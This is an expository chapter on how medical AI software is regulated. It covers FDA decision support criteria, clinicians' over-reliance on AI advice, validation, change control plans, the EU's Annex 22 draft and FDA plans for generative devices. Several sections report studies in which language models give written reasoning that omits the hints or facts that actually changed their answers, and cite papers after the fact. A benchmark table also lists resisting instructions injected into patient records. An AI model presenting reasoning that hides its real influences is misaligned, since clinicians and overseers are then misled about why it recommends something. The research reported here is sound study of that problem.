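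A language model that cites papers looks closer to the drug rule than to the risk score, since the doctor can read its sources. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a similar program that ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. The exemption applies only if the doctor can see the full studies and which of them best match the patient. That program's ranking comes from the studies, whereas a language model may select a drug based on patterns in its training data and then find a paper to cite for it.

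In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues study models that retrieve documents and cite them. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model actually used the document to produce the statement. Citing a document to support a statement the model produced without it is called post-rationalisation. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

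Language models often cite sources that do not fully support their answers. Wu, Wu and colleagues, in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its individual statements were still unsupported. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that a real paper cited for something it does not establish is more insidious than an invented one, because a doctor will notice the error only by reading the paper. It concludes that language models fail the fourth criterion, partly because a model's later account of its reasoning is simply more output.

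That conclusion depends on what "basis" means. It could mean the cause of the recommendation, which a citation seldom shows, or a sufficient reason to follow it. A good trial in similar patients may be a sufficient reason, whatever led the model to cite it, and doctors often accept colleagues' advice on such grounds. The statute's purpose, which is to let doctors use their own judgement, fits the second meaning better.

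A paper that supports a model's recommendation can still leave out something important. A doctor might ask which of two blood thinners to give a patient with weak kidneys, when respectable trials support each drug. The model recommends one and cites its trial accurately. The doctor can confirm that the choice is defensible, but not why the model preferred it. The preference might come from the patient's kidney function, or from a brand name the doctor mentioned in the question. A search for the best evidence on both drugs would reveal what the model left out, but the doctor would then be doing most of the work they wanted the model to do.

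### Whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes

The fourth criterion assumes that a professional who is given the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested something close to this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), published in JAMA. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The participants read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were.

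Participants first worked without AI and then saw a model's scores for further cases. Some scores came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw an explanation of each score, a heat map over the X-ray that marked the areas that most influenced the score.

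| Advice | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model (the figures are rounded), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped a little or not at all, and they did not restore the clinicians' unaided accuracy. The cases were written exercises, and a hospital team might have caught more errors. A heat map also explains less than the disclosures on the FDA's list. A program that reads X-rays would be a device regardless of the fourth criterion, so the study tests the reasoning behind that criterion, not the software it covers.

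Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation in *Care to Explain?* (2024). They showed chest X-rays and AI advice to 220 doctors. Some saw the relevant area of the patient's own X-ray highlighted, and others saw typical images from past cases. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% with highlighting and 85.3% with past cases. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with highlighting and 26.1% with past cases. Highlighting seems to have made doctors more likely to accept good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice.

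Written explanations may be even riskier. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues gave 85 healthcare practitioners AI advice on chest X-rays. Written explanations led them to rely on the AI too much, and adding a heat map reduced the effect. Explanations helped most when they were accurate for correct advice and visibly poor for incorrect advice, which is hard to achieve with a model that writes equally fluently in both cases.

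More recent experiments have not supported the prediction either. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's estimates cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement could have been due to chance, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them.

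Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a randomised trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The 44 participating physicians in Pakistan had each completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 73.3% in this group and 84.9% in the group with sound recommendations. Readable text, the physicians' own knowledge and their training in AI were together not enough to prevent the errors from lowering scores. The trial did not compare recommendations with and without explanations, so it cannot show whether better explanations would have helped.

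None of these experiments gave doctors everything on the FDA's list. A doctor who knew that a model had performed badly in patients over 80 might have caught the bias that the heat maps did not reveal. This would need to be tested, because a busy clinician has to remember the warning and connect it with the patient.

### Stated reasoning and actual influences

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the result looks rather like MYCIN's trace. This reasoning may affect the answer but, unlike MYCIN's trace, it can omit other factors that affected the answer.

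Researchers can test whether a model's explanation gives the real reason for its answer by adding something to the question that ought not to matter. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In some prompts they arranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always "A", and in others they suggested an answer. The models often followed the pattern or the suggestion, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across a set of 13 tasks. Their explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

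In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the same idea to newer models, trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint and picked out the cases where the hint had changed the answer. The model's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Those models are now well out of date, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. A developer can use the same method to check a current model, but a doctor reading the reasoning has no comparable way to tell that something is missing.

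*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compared the influences a model claimed in its explanations with the measured effects of changing facts in the question. The researchers used medical questions, among others. They had a second model alter one fact in a question, such as a symptom or the patient's sex, and measured how far the answer shifted. In some medical cases, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. This could matter more to a doctor than a missing citation. If a patient's sex changed the recommendation but the explanation mentioned only the laboratory results, the doctor would check those results, find them in order and agree.

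### The criterion as a division of responsibility

Defenders of the fourth criterion can reply that Congress had to separate products that the FDA reviews from advice that doctors assess themselves, as they do with textbooks and journal articles, and was not proposing a theory of how software works. On this view, the doctor is responsible for a decision if the developer provides enough information to make it independently. It does not matter whether the program has rules or whether its explanation reproduces every step. The wording supports this reading, because the criterion is about what the software is intended to enable and whose judgement is meant to decide. The history supports it too, since the exemption of the 1980s also depended on the doctor's position and not on the program's design.

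Australia has divided responsibility without asking anyone to review the basis for the software's recommendations. Under 2021 advice, decision support software can be exempt from registration if it only makes or supports recommendations to health professionals, does not process medical images or signals directly, and is not intended to replace clinical judgement. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* observes that the clinician's independent role helps to shield developers from the regulator's attention. The American criterion at least gives doctors information about the data, the method and the results in return for the responsibility.

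The defence is weaker on fairness. It is reasonable to hold doctors responsible for errors they could have caught, but less reasonable to do so because the developer intended them to catch errors, especially when experiments show that they often do not. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) identifies the same gap in European law, which uses the software's intended purpose to distinguish informing a decision from driving it, even though AI's practical influence depends on how clinicians behave.

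Regulators could measure that behaviour. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (2020) proposed that they require fuller studies of how physicians and nurses react to an AI's outputs. The FDA accepts that developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that their software meets the fourth criterion, but it does not specify what the tests should measure. A useful test would include planted errors. For example, thirty doctors could each review 20 recommendations, four of them wrong, and the developer could report how many of the 120 errors the doctors caught and how many of the 480 sound recommendations they rejected. The same test would work for a drug rule, a risk score or a language model, and nobody would have to determine what its advice was actually based on.

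## Validating medical device software and approving its changes

The manufacturer of software that the FDA regulates as a medical device must write down what the software should do, gather evidence that it does it, and repeat much of this work after every change. This is a harder test than letting a doctor review the basis for the software's advice. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) explains how to meet it, using principles from ordinary software engineering. The agency said that these principles apply to any software and that many parts of the industry had followed them for well over 20 years.

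The FDA had reason to worry about software changes. It attributed 242 of the 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. In 192 of those, the manufacturer had introduced the defect by changing the software after its release.

### From user need to validation

Manufacturers call this process design control. The example in the table is a hypothetical device from later FDA guidance. Its software examines chest X-rays and moves those that probably show a misplaced feeding tube up the radiologist's queue. The figures given here for the device are invented unless the text says otherwise.

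| Step | What it means | Feeding-tube software |
|---|---|---|
| User need | What the device should do for the people who use it | Radiologists need to see misplaced tubes sooner |
| Design input | The need, restated as requirements that someone can test | Flag at least 90% of misplaced tubes in adult hospital patients, on listed X-ray machines |
| Design output | What the developers produce | Design documents, code, trained weights, instructions for users |
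| Verification | Evidence that the output meets the input | A test on X-rays that the developers did not use for training |
| Validation | Evidence that the finished device meets the user need | A study of whether radiologists find misplaced tubes sooner |

According to the FDA, "It is not possible to validate software without predetermined and documented software requirements." The requirements should cover every input, output and function, and the design specification should be complete enough that programmers never have to improvise. Each requirement must be traceable, and developers must set the expected result of each test in advance. But the FDA did not require developers to finish the specification before coding. It expected requirements to change during a project and left the choice of development method to the manufacturer.

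IEC 62304, an international standard first published in 2006, describes the software life cycle in more detail. It divides software into three classes by the worst harm a failure could cause: no injury (A), a non-serious injury (B), and death or serious injury (C). Developers must document a detailed design for each unit of class C software, but not for class A software. The consulting firm Innolitics suggests reading the 2002 principles as a commentary on the standard. IEC 62304 is widely used but not law everywhere, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns against describing a standard as a legal mandate just because it is relevant.

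Some of the framework has changed since 2002. On 2 February 2026 the Quality Management System Regulation took effect, replacing most of the old American text with a reference to ISO 13485, the international standard for device manufacturers' quality systems. The FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar as a whole, and ISO 13485 has its own clauses on design inputs, outputs, verification and validation. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* also replaced one section of the 2002 principles, but the principles for software inside a device remain. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software* identifies the replaced section as Section 6, which covered software that manufacturers use in their factories and quality systems.

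### What a requirement can say about a classifier

The requirement for the feeding-tube software is easy to test. Suppose the developers collect 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes and the software flags 376 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval from 91.2% to 95.9%. The whole interval is above 90%, so the software passes.

But 50 of those X-rays came from an older type of machine, and the software flagged only 40 of them, or 80%, with an interval from 67% to 89%. On the other machines it flagged 336 of 350, or 96%. The software almost certainly falls short on X-rays from the older machines, but the overall figure doesn't show this. A separate requirement for each type of machine would have revealed the problem, though only if the developers had thought to divide the cases that way.

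Nobody can write a requirement that maps each image to an answer. Radiologists know where a feeding tube should run, but they cannot define in pixels what a misplaced one looks like in every patient, which is why developers train a model. The expected result for each test image therefore comes from radiologists who have examined it, not from the specification. The specification limits how many misplaced tubes the software may miss without determining which ones.

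Traceability also becomes much coarser. Developers can still trace the code that loads an image or reorders the queue, but millions of weights all trace to the same requirement for sensitivity. Measures of test coverage lose most of their value too. The FDA described several, including the share of program statements that the tests execute. In a conventional program, different inputs send the computer down different branches, so high coverage takes many tests. A single X-ray may execute nearly every statement in a neural network, so nearly full coverage provides almost no evidence that the network works.

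The FDA's 2002 principles did include one method that suits learned models, statistical testing, in which developers generate large numbers of random inputs that reflect how people will use the software. The FDA presented it as an advanced addition to tests based on the specification and the code, and noted that it requires a stable product.

Developers can also write some requirements about combinations of outputs. In *Hallucinations and constraints*, Baxter and Jannin (2026) consider software that labels the phase of a hysterectomy at each moment. Surgeons can state rules about the order of the phases, such as that closing comes last. Baxter and Jannin replaced the last step of a neural network with a calculation that chooses the most probable sequence the rules allow. In simulated operations, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 62.9% and ordering errors disappeared. They acknowledge that the gain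 in accuracy may not carry over to real surgery, because the same rules had generated the simulated operations. The guarantee about order would carry over, but it could force a wrong label when a surgeon had good reason to depart from the usual sequence.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model that does well on its developer's data may do badly elsewhere. Epic's electronic record system, used by many American hospitals, included a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

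Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It also produced alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

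The model was a form of logistic regression, closer to a lender's scorecard than to a neural network, so its complexity had little to do with the failure. Epic had enough data to develop it, about 405,000 patient encounters, but they came from three health systems and dated from 2013 to 2015. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may account for part of the gap. A requirement to detect 80% of sepsis cases is of little use unless it specifies what counts as a case and how soon the model must detect it.

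Hospitals were using the model without FDA authorisation, so the study is not evidence that the FDA's validation process failed. The agency's policy on decision support was still a draft in 2021, but since September 2022 its guidance has treated sepsis alarms as devices. Epic has since changed the model, so the 2021 results describe an old version. In October 2022 the medical news outlet STAT reported that the company had revised its definition of sepsis onset and now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before using it on patients.

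### From locked models to planned changes

Training a model separately at each hospital might have helped in Michigan, but it fits badly with device regulation because every hospital would have a slightly different product from the one the regulator had reviewed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer generally has to apply again to make a significant change. The same expectation applies to hardware such as pacemakers, so it need not have come from expert systems.

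A locked model meets this expectation. *AEGIS*, an October 2026 article on governing adaptive medical AI, reports that marketed devices are still generally locked, although the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June. Locking ensures that the evidence still applies to the version doctors use, but that version's mistakes also remain until the manufacturer obtains permission to correct them.

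In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed a way round this. A manufacturer could describe its future changes when it first applied, and the FDA would review the device and the changes together. Congress gave these predetermined change control plans a basis in law in December 2022. The agency explained what they should contain in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain, it keeps the same three parts:

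- The description of modifications lists the specific changes. It says how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.
- The modification protocol says how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

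### Permitted and forbidden retraining

The plan for the feeding-tube software might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on new X-rays and release the new version without a new application if it meets two targets on test images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Sensitivity (the share of misplaced tubes that it flags) must rise from 94% to at least 96%, and specificity (the share of correctly placed tubes that it leaves unflagged) must fall by no more than two points. The manufacturer could release a version with 97% sensitivity and a one-point fall in specificity, but if specificity fell by three points, it could not use the plan to release that version, however high the sensitivity.

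In the FDA's version of the example, the manufacturer then uses the same images to train the model to recognise pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it needs a new application because the plan did not mention it. A missed pneumothorax has different consequences from a missed feeding tube, and the FDA has not reviewed whether the same accuracy is enough for the new function.

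Other hypothetical cases in the guidance show how closely a manufacturer has to follow its plan.

| Device | Change | New application? |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Works with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | No |
| Skin lesion software | Uses images from a thermographic camera, which the plan does not mention | Yes |
| Intensive care monitor | Retrained to give fewer false alarms, within the plan's limit on lost sensitivity | No |
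| Intensive care monitor | Retrained and found to predict instability before it begins, which the manufacturer wants to advertise | Yes |
| Ventilator adviser | Retrained for a patient group named in the plan, but with a different reference standard for the correct answer | Yes |

The second change to the monitor illustrates a drawback of this approach. Retraining can produce a useful ability that nobody planned, and the manufacturer cannot promote it until the FDA has reviewed it.

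Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, report a real update made under a plan. Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes the updated device, Fibresolve. It helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only CT scans. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes in age, sex and a measurement of lung capacity, and it falls back on version 1 when any of this information is missing.

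The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had contributed training data. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. The difference in sensitivity was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 9.1. This difference could be due to chance, but the plan only required the researchers to show that version 2 was not worse by 10 points or more, which they did easily.

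Ten points is a generous margin for a device that finds fewer than half of the cases. A new version could be several points worse and still pass if the test was large enough, although the plan also required it to meet the original minimums of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise. But the test cases came from records from 2005 to 2018, so they are weak evidence about today's scanners and patients. They would also become less useful if IMVARIA tested many future versions on them and kept whichever did best.

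### What the plan keeps fixed

Before change plans, the FDA reviewed one set of weights and expected the manufacturer to keep it. A change plan is also a fixed specification, but it covers the permitted changes, the method of testing them and the pass marks. Within those limits, the manufacturer can change the weights and, in Fibresolve's case, part of the model's architecture.

The FDA still relies on older software engineering practices. It recommends a table that traces each planned change to the methods that will support it, and it requires verification and validation against criteria that the manufacturer has set in advance. It also treats the approved plan as a characteristic of the device, so changing the plan will generally require a new application, as changing the weights used to.

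A learned classifier never had a complete specification for the manufacturer to give up. The original application specified how often the feeding-tube software should be right, and the plan does the same for later versions. The FDA does give up the chance to examine each new version before it is used on patients. It relies on the manufacturer to run the agreed tests honestly, and a manufacturer that departs from its plan may be breaking the law.

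This works best when people retrain the model occasionally and test every version. The guidance also allows for software that updates itself, possibly continuously and differently at each hospital. The FDA says it will consider such plans and suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go. For such software, the approved specification would describe a process that produces models, and each version might be replaced before anyone had enough results to judge it, as with the bank that refits its default model every month.

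Small losses can also add up over repeated updates. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates that each lost two percentage points of sensitivity could all pass, for a total loss of ten points. The FDA avoids this in its intensive care monitor example by comparing the retrained model with the original device.

### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices do not have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).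 The two studies evidently counted different sets of devices.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026. For nine of them, the FDA's database did not match the device's own public summary, which makes the plans hard to count. Their use seems to be growing, since the FDA cleared 22 of the 34 devices in 2025. The agency recently refused to grant a premarket review exemption to software that detects abnormalities in medical images, which leaves plans as its preferred way to manage changes.

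Dabek and colleagues see the low numbers as a missed opportunity and think that unidentified barriers remain. One may be that a manufacturer has to know which changes it will want, and how it will test them, before seeing the device in ordinary use.

### Monitoring after approval

A plan controls the changes a manufacturer makes, but even a locked model can become less accurate because of distribution shift, such as when a hospital buys new scanners. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because it is not a reportable event. A doctor might report one missed tube that injured a patient, but nobody has to report that the share of tubes the software misses has risen from 6% to 16%.

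Such a decline is also hard for one hospital to notice. Radiologists eventually read every X-ray in the queue, so the hospital can count the misplaced tubes that the software failed to flag. A hospital with five misplaced tubes a month would have 60 cases in a year. At the original miss rate of 6%, it would expect three or four misses, with only about a 3% chance of eight or more. If it investigates whenever it counts at least eight misses in a year, it has a 76% chance of detecting, after a full year, that the miss rate has risen to 16%. Twenty such hospitals could collect 60 cases in less than three weeks by pooling their results. The manufacturer is best placed to organise this, but it would also have to check each hospital separately, because a serious problem at one might not show up in the pooled results.

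The FDA suggests that a change plan cover how the manufacturer will monitor the device in use, how it will detect worse performance in particular patient groups, and when it will return to an earlier version. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a plan covers these points. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that none of the public summaries it examined described continuous monitoring or stated what decline in performance would lead to retraining. The confidential plans may contain more, but hospitals cannot use them to compare products.

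For AI devices in general, draft guidance from 2025 discusses plans to detect changes in the data after release, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. In September of that year, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The topics included performance measures, sources of data, signs that a device needs reassessment, and the way people and AI work together, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The law firm suggested that a maker of imaging software might describe automatic alerts for changes in the data, combined with periodic review by radiologists. Combining them makes sense because alerts can detect that the images have changed but not whether the software's answers are still right. Radiologists can judge the answers, but they have time to check only a sample.

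Comments were due by 1 December 2025, and the FDA stressed that the request set no new expectations for manufacturers. The agency returned to monitoring in August 2026, when it sought views on generative devices (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

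## Outputs that vary: an EU draft for drug factories and an FDA paper on generative devices

A predetermined change control plan covers changes between versions of a model. A generative model can also give different outputs for the same input, so testing each case once does not establish how the software will respond. In July 2025 European medicines regulators published a draft that would keep such models out of critical work in drug factories. In August 2026 the FDA asked the public about a different idea, testing them roughly as the medical profession tests doctors.

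A language model that drafts discharge instructions is a useful test case for both the EU draft and the FDA paper. The model reads the hospital record and writes instructions telling a patient who is leaving hospital which medicines to take, which symptoms to watch for and when to come back. A doctor then approves or corrects them. The EU draft does not apply to hospitals, but its requirements are general enough to try on this product.

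### What draft Annex 22 allows

Factories that make medicines for the EU must follow its rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), and a draft annex to those rules, *Annex 22*, would add guidance on AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the six-page draft with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates. *Annex 22* covers critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. One example would be software that examines photographs of filled vials and rejects the cracked ones.

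The EU draft is for models that learn from data "rather than being explicitly programmed", so it is not aimed at expert systems. But it keeps the assumption that the same input gives the same output, so a model in critical use must be locked and deterministic. Models that keep learning and models whose outputs may vary "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft also explicitly bars generative AI and large language models from critical uses. Factories may use them for other work if qualified staff make sure that the outputs are suitable.

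The models that remain face demanding tests:

- An expert in the manufacturing process describes the inputs the model will meet, including rare ones, and divides them into subgroups, such as factory sites or types of defect.
- The expert sets the pass marks before testing. They must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces.
- The test data must represent every subgroup, with enough cases for statistical confidence and labels that someone has carefully verified.
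- The people who train the model must not have seen the test data. The factory controls and logs access to the data, and records how often it has used them.

Most of this suits learned models well. Testing each subgroup would have exposed the feeding-tube software's weakness on older X-ray machines, and the record of uses would show whether a company had reused its test cases too often. Under the draft, factories would also record which features drove each test result, using methods such as SHAP, and consider having the model output "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

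These tests would not apply to the discharge software. Its use is critical because a wrong dose can injure a patient, and the draft excludes language models from critical uses even if a person approves every output.

### Repeatable outputs and correct outputs

The draft first excludes models whose outputs vary, then presents the exclusion of language models as a consequence. The second exclusion would follow from the first only if every language model gave varying outputs.

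Commercial language models generally give varying answers to the same request. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, repeatedly sent 70 requests to seven commercial models, using two routes for each model. Each request asked whether documents about a blood glucose meter met one recommendation in FDA guidance. All 14 combinations of model and route gave differing answers to at least one request, and 12 changed their verdict at least once. In one case, five identical requests on the same day produced one "Satisfied", one "Not satisfied" and three "Cannot determine". The passages the models cited as evidence changed even more often than the verdicts.

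Operators cannot always prevent this by setting the model to choose the most probable word each time. Twelve of the 14 combinations rejected or ignored that setting. One model accepted it, but its verdict still changed on four requests sent through one of its routes. A server often processes several requests together, and the grouping can alter the order in which it adds rounded numbers. The tiny differences that result can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally probable, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

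Suzuki then ran a downloadable model on a single server, using software that removes the effect of grouping. All 700 outputs over two days were identical, character for character. When the software was off and eight senders submitted requests at once, the output varied for 58 of the 70 requests. Suzuki's company sells a system of this kind, but the experiment shows that a language model can be deterministic. The result still depends on the hardware, since moving the whole system to another type of graphics processor changed 34 of 776 verdicts.

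A hospital could therefore run a language model that always wrote the same discharge instructions from the same record. Draft Annex 22 would still exclude the model, and the instructions would not necessarily be any better. Suppose a model writes ten drafts for each of 100 patients, and 40 of the 1,000 drafts contain a wrong dose. If the errors occur at random, the hospital can generate two drafts for each patient and send any disagreement about doses to a doctor. Both drafts would be wrong for only about one patient in 600. But if the same four patients get the same wrong dose in all ten drafts, comparing drafts won't catch the errors. A deterministic model always repeats its errors this way, so the hospital loses that check, although determinism does help an auditor reproduce a result and see what an update has changed.

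### The objections and the expert workshop

Even without the ban, some of the draft's tests would be hard to apply to a language model. Drapeau (2026) gives four reasons in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. A factory cannot inspect the supplier's training data, so it cannot prove that its test cases were not among them. The model's explanation of an answer is itself generated output. The probability the model gives to a word does not measure how likely the statement is to be true. The supplier may also change the model without telling the factory.

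Test data is less of a problem than Drapeau suggests, because the draft lets a company collect it after training. The hospital could use the records of patients discharged after the supplier froze the model's weights, although stock phrases in those records might still resemble the training text. Unannounced changes to the model are harder to deal with, because the hospital's test results would apply to a model it no longer had.

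Drapeau also notes that few companies have measured the human performance that a model must match. Suppose the hospital checks 500 sets of instructions written by doctors and finds serious errors in 30 (6%), then checks 500 of the model's drafts and finds them in 20 (4%). The model's error rate is lower, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.7 points worse to 4.7 points better. Measuring the baseline is worthwhile for any kind of model, because without it nobody can tell whether the software is an improvement.

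Drapeau mainly argues that factories already manage a component whose outputs vary, namely people, by training staff, testing them on particular tasks and continuing to monitor their work. Drapeau would test a named person using a particular version of the software, for example by checking whether the reviewer notices an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. The draft already requires some of this. If a factory tests a permitted model less thoroughly because a human makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's performance as it would any other manual work. The idea's weakness is that reviewers often miss errors in AI advice, as the experiments with doctors showed, so the employer would have to fail some reviewers and not simply train them.

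The consultation closed in October 2025 and suggested support for allowing generative AI, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, its page on a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026. In an interview with Bioprocess Online (2026), EMA's Brendan Cuddy said the feedback favoured judging each use by its risk rather than classifying models by technology. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) gave the workshop's opening topic, on adaptive and probabilistic models, to a speaker from EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation.

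EMA asked the experts about guardrails, which are controls that check or block a model's output. If a model drafts discharge instructions, for example, an ordinary program could compare every drug and dose with the list the doctor approved and block any mismatch. This would work even if the wording varied, but it could not detect a mistake in the approved list or a confusing warning. EMA also asked whether some critical decisions would be unsafe to leave to a model under any combination of guardrails and human oversight. This is a better question than whether the model is deterministic because it takes into account the consequences of an error.

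The text was still a draft in October 2026, when EMA published its workshop report. Suzuki notes that the drafting group has discussed allowing generative models under a risk-based approach, but the published draft still excludes them. EMA expected publication in early 2027, according to the minutes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026).

### The FDA's two axes of risk

The FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. It contains no policy, draft or final, and sets no expectations for manufacturers' applications. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy may be months or years away.

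The paper's starting point is that risk depends on what the software does and on what would follow from a wrong output. The first axis has four levels, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes:

1. The software gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for heart disease risk.
2. It directs an action, such as telling someone to seek emergency care.
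3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts entirely by itself.

The second axis runs from limited to severe consequences. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although both are only information. Software that on its own prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. As in the OCC's framework for bank examiners, the type of model matters less than how independently it acts and how much harm it could cause.

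The discharge software directs actions, since its drafts tell patients what to take. A wrong date for removing a bandage would do little harm, but a wrong dose of a blood thinner could be fatal, so the product as a whole belongs near the severe end. It might rank higher still if the hospital sent drafts straight to patients, who are less able than doctors to spot a mistake. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive. If a chatbot answered patients' questions, the conversation could also drift from general information into instructions. The FDA counts too much caution as an error as well as too little, so software that sent every worried patient to the emergency department would not be safe.

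Covington points out that the axes do not determine whether software is a medical device, how much evidence each position requires, or how the positions correspond to the three existing device classes. The discharge software may fall outside the FDA's authority if it only helps with paperwork, and the paper does not settle this.

### Testing competence

Examiners test doctors on a sample of knowledge and skills, watch trainees at work and reassess them later, because they cannot test doctors on every patient they might meet. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative devices, whose possible inputs are also too many to list. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* compares the first stage, benchmarking, with board exams, and the second, clinical confirmation, with supervised practice.

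Benchmarking means running the finished product through large sets of test cases outside patient care. The FDA would test the product as the company has configured it, not just the general-purpose model inside it. The table lists the FDA's ten elements and an invented test of the discharge software for each.

| Element | Possible test of the discharge software |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Tells a heart failure patient when weight gain is urgent |
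| Staying within its task | Ignores text in the record that tries to give it new instructions |
| Admitting uncertainty | Flags two conflicting doses instead of choosing one |
| Clinical knowledge | Notices that a new drug interacts with an old one |
| Gathering information | Notices that a kidney test is missing |
| Calculation | Adjusts a dose correctly for weight or kidney function |
| Communication | Writes instructions that a poor reader can follow |
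| Robustness | Gives the same doses in ten drafts from one record |
| Performance across groups | Is as accurate for older patients as for younger ones |
| Acting through other software | Waits for approval before cancelling an appointment |

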